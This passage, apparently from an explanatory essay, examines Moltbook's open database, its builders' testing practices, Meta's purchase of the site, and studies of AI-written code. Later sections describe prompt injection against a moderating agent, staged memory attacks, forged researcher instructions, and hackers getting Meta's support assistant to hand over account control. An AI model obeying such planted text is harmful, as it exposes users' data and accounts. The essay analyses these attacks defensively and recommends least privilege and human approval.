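Schlicht's post on X implies that a person with an idea can now ship a product without programmers. Moltbook is his best evidence, since it went from an idea to a working forum within days. Laurie Voss makes the case more generally in *We are all Product Engineers now*, which Willison quoted in September 2026. Voss argues that the cost of writing code has collapsed, that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating it are following, and that the remaining work is to find out what people want and define it precisely. Voss admits to "assuming it gets there", but Moltbook still needed outside help. Wiz was helping with repairs three days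 after the launch, and Schlicht soon asked O'Reilly for help too. Schlicht also had a co-founder, Ben Parr, whose part in building the site is unknown.

Schlicht thought agents made unusually helpful users. In StationLM's transcript of the TBPN interview, he says everyone on a network for language models is "very, very good at coding and debugging". That skill helps with faults users run into, such as a failed API request. But an open database causes no errors, so an agent using Moltbook normally would have had nothing to report.

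O'Reilly told 404 Media that "more people building is a good thing", but he wants new builders to learn security as fast as they learn vibe coding. The common flaws are old, so new builders can study them instead of repeating them. But they may not realize they need to until a stranger gains access to their database.

Wiz wants to improve vibe coding rather than slow it down, and it puts less of the burden on the builder. It wants coding assistants to turn on RLS whenever they set up a Supabase database, and hosting platforms to scan for exposed keys and unsafe settings. Turning on RLS by default would protect even a builder who has never heard of it, and Supabase's later change to its defaults follows the same reasoning. Scans are the weaker half of the proposal because somebody has to act on the warnings. Supabase already offered a scan before Moltbook launched, and the tables stayed open.

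John Carlin, a cybersecurity lawyer and former US assistant attorney general, was more critical in *Moltbook, Part 2*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss. He said that vibe coding often involves minimal human review and tends to leave out protections that an experienced programmer would include. Research comparing human and AI code is less clear on this point. Carlin advised people not to connect their agents to platforms like Moltbook until the platforms could verify identities, control access and store credentials safely. He wanted developers to build in security from the start.

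Carlin did not say that someone must read every line, but the developer Manton Reece does. In *Read the code*, Reece (2026) answered Steinberger, "I read everything AI helps me with," and added that skimming code takes hardly any time. Reece was not writing about Moltbook. Together, though, the two views suggest that somebody should read a live service's code before strangers trust it with their data, even if neither man states this rule outright. The best argument for it is that reading code takes little effort compared with the harm a leak can do, and the people whose data leaks had no say in whether anyone checked.

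Someone reading Moltbook's code might still have missed the flaw. A command was missing, and the reader would have had to know that it belonged there.

### What Steinberger does instead of reading

Steinberger, who wrote the software that Schlicht's agent runs on, also ships code he hasn't read. He has far more experience than most vibe coders, having spent 13 years on PSPDFKit, a toolkit for displaying PDF files in apps. Versolexis' *The creator of Clawd* transcribes an interview in which he explained his methods to Gergely Orosz of The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter and podcast.

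Steinberger calls himself the architect. He discusses each feature with a coding agent, which starts work only when he tells it to build. He doesn't read most of the code, because much of it just moves data from one form to another, but he watches it scroll past. If a task takes much longer than he expected, he suspects he has made a mistake.

Above all, he relies on "closing the loop", which means giving the agent a way to check its own work. The agent writes tests for each feature, runs them and fixes whatever fails. Before any code goes out, it has to pass linting (an automatic check for common mistakes), a build and all the tests, which Steinberger together calls the full gate. For OpenClaw, he also had an agent design tests that install the whole product in a clean container, connect it to a real language model and ask the model what is in an image.

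*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) makes a good argument for working this way. Kindel looks most closely at the specification and then at the automated checks, reasoning that closely examining what a check measures is more useful than skimming every change. This approach only works if the check measures the right thing.

| Steinberger's check | Is Moltbook known to have had it? | Could it have caught the open database? |
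|---|---|---|
| Discussing the design before building | Partly: Schlicht says the architecture was his idea | Yes, if someone had asked who could read each table |
| Tests that the agent writes and runs | No | Only if one test acted as a stranger |
| Linting, building and running all tests before release | No | Only if the tests covered access |
| Trying out the whole product in a clean container | No | Only if the trial included a visitor who wasn't signed in |
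| Watching the code as the agent writes it | No | Possibly, if the person noticed the missing command |

Schlicht may have used some of these checks without mentioning them. But ordinary tests would probably have passed anyway, because an agent can register and post whether the database is open or closed. Moltbook needed a test that requested the agents' names and API keys using only the publishable key, and stopped the release if any came back. Wiz's researchers made almost exactly this request, and the database returned the data.

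Steinberger had a similar problem with an earlier project, which became slow because the database automatically ran a set of commands whenever certain data arrived. The commands were in a single file with an unhelpful name, and the AI model didn't find them until Steinberger asked whether the system had any side effects. He concluded that everything is "just the right question away". A first-time builder may not know to ask about the database, as someone with his experience would.

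Steinberger's checks don't catch everything either. O'Reilly found several security flaws in OpenClaw and in ClawdHub, the site where its users share add-ons. One let him upload an image file containing code that ran on the site. But he told 404 Media that Steinberger responded immediately and started releasing fixes, and O'Reilly wrote some of the fixes himself. He could do that because OpenClaw is open source, so outsiders can read code that Steinberger hasn't read. Moltbook's users had no confirmed copy of the live site's code.

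Orosz called OpenClaw a "YOLO" project and told listeners to be skeptical of its methods, though he expected many of them to spread to production software. Each owner runs their own copy of OpenClaw, whereas Moltbook kept every agent's key in one database, so a single mistake exposed them all.

### Running a site is a different job from building one

A mistake in new code does no harm until someone releases the code, so a developer has time to test it in private and ask for a review. An agent running a live site may not have that time, because deleting a post or answering a message affects users immediately.

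Such an agent also has to read strangers' posts to moderate them, and any post may contain a prompt injection. Platformer cites Willison's "lethal trifecta", three features that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. If Clawd Clawderberg did everything Schlicht told The Verge it did, it probably had all three, since it would have managed the site, read the posts and run Moltbook's social media account.

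OpenClaw's memory adds to the risk. The security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Platformer, warned that an attacker can feed an agent several harmless-looking pieces of text, which the agent stores and later combines into a working attack. An agent that moderates thousands of posts would give attackers many chances to try this. There is no public evidence that anyone did it to Clawd Clawderberg.

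O'Reilly told 404 Media that an agent should have only the access it needs, and that owners should check what it can reach and isolate it so that a break-in does limited damage. Under this advice, a moderating agent could be allowed to hide a post and record the reason, but not to access API keys or delete anything permanently. The owner's computer needs protection too. According to Krebs on Security (2026), O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured OpenClaw control page can let outsiders read every credential the agent uses. If the agent runs a website, those could include the site's credentials.

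Security reports are even harder to hand to an agent, because each one comes from a stranger asking for changes to the system. O'Reilly meant well when he sent instructions for Schlicht's AI, but someone pretending to be a researcher could have sent instructions that exposed more of the database, and an agent with full access might have followed them. It would be safer for the agent to confirm the fault and draft a repair on a copy of the site, and for a person to approve the change.

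An agent could still have helped with the part that went badly, when O'Reilly waited a day without a reply. It could have acknowledged reports at any hour and alerted the owner to the serious ones without any control over the database.

Handing operations to an agent also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Schlicht owned the site, so he remained responsible for what he delegated, but he told NBC News that he had no idea what the agent was doing. Someone whose post disappeared could not tell whether Schlicht had chosen to remove it, the agent had misjudged it, or another user had tricked the agent into deleting it.

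Meta had a clearer failure of this kind in 2026, after it connected an AI support assistant to Instagram's account recovery system. Hackers took over high-profile accounts by asking the assistant to link new email addresses to them. Willison found the story hard to believe at first, but said multiple sources had verified it. He thought it hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked. The error was letting the assistant change who controlled an account without separate proof of ownership, so reading its code more carefully might not have helped. Meta is a large company with many engineers, so this danger isn't limited to people who vibe code alone.

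### What did Meta buy?

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. The companies did not disclose the price. Schlicht and Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research unit, on 16 March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, wrote in an internal post quoted by TechRadar that the Moltbook team had found a way for agents to prove who they are and deal with each other for their owners, and had set up a registry that ties each agent to a person.

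This is a reason to buy an idea and hire the people who had it. The news report *Meta Acquires AI Social Hub Moltbook to Bolster Superintelligence Labs* calls the deal "a talent grab". Meta has enough engineers to rewrite a weekend's work, so it didn't much need the code to be good. The Next Web said that the site's vulnerabilities had not been "disqualifying". Because the price is secret, the sale doesn't show how highly Meta valued any part of Moltbook.

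The registry is also weak evidence of good code, since in January the site couldn't reliably tell an agent from a person. Moltbook may have improved its identity checks before the sale, but Meta's praise for the approach doesn't show how well it worked.

Shah said that existing users could stay for the time being. The spokesperson promised "secure agentic experiences" without explaining what would change at Moltbook.

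### How do the lessons fit later evidence?

Moltbook shows that a service its founder says was written by AI can attract thousands of people before anyone checks who can read its database. One site can't show how often this happens, especially one that became famous because it drew a crowd and then turned out to have left its database open to anyone. Nobody counted the vibe-coded sites that launched the same week with secure databases. Nobody built the same forum by hand in the same few days either, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much of the problem came from AI-written code and how much from haste.

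*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

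The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate of the gain associated with AI is smaller, about 1.5 times, and they are less sure of its size than its direction. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into more pieces.

This supports Schlicht's view that AI lets people build more, but the estimated gain was larger in newer projects. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Moltbook was new in January, the kind of project where AI seems to help most. Maintaining it for years could be slower.

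Human review did not keep up. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reece's practice of reading everything would be hard to sustain at that company, which labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by the end.

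The company replaced much human checking with automatic checking, roughly as Wiz recommends, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes did not seem to lead to extra bug fixes. The researchers warn that these measures miss some defects and incidents. The measures would probably have missed Moltbook's flaw too, since nobody undoes a change that appears to work. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and still had people review most changes, so its results are weak evidence about a founder working with no known review.

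AI developers don't treat unread code as safe by default. Willison quotes a statement from Anthropic that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. The safeguards listed in the statement include many tests, automated security reviews and daily fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, could replace some human review with a stronger method. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI should prove its code correct so that people don't have to review it. A small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the model makes mistakes while writing a proof.

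Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a big step in that direction. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

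The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which already tested them by fuzzing, or trying many inputs. A proof can cover every input up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs finish without crashing or making memory errors. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

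Moltbook's database also answered Wiz's requests without crashing, so this kind of proof would not have revealed the leak. Somebody would have had to ask for proof of a different property, such as that a visitor who hasn't signed in can never read an API key, and the proof would have had to cover the database's settings as well as the site's code. That property is easy to state once someone thinks of it. A precise rule for which posts a moderator should remove is much harder to write, so proofs would help less with the job Schlicht said he had given his agent after the launch.
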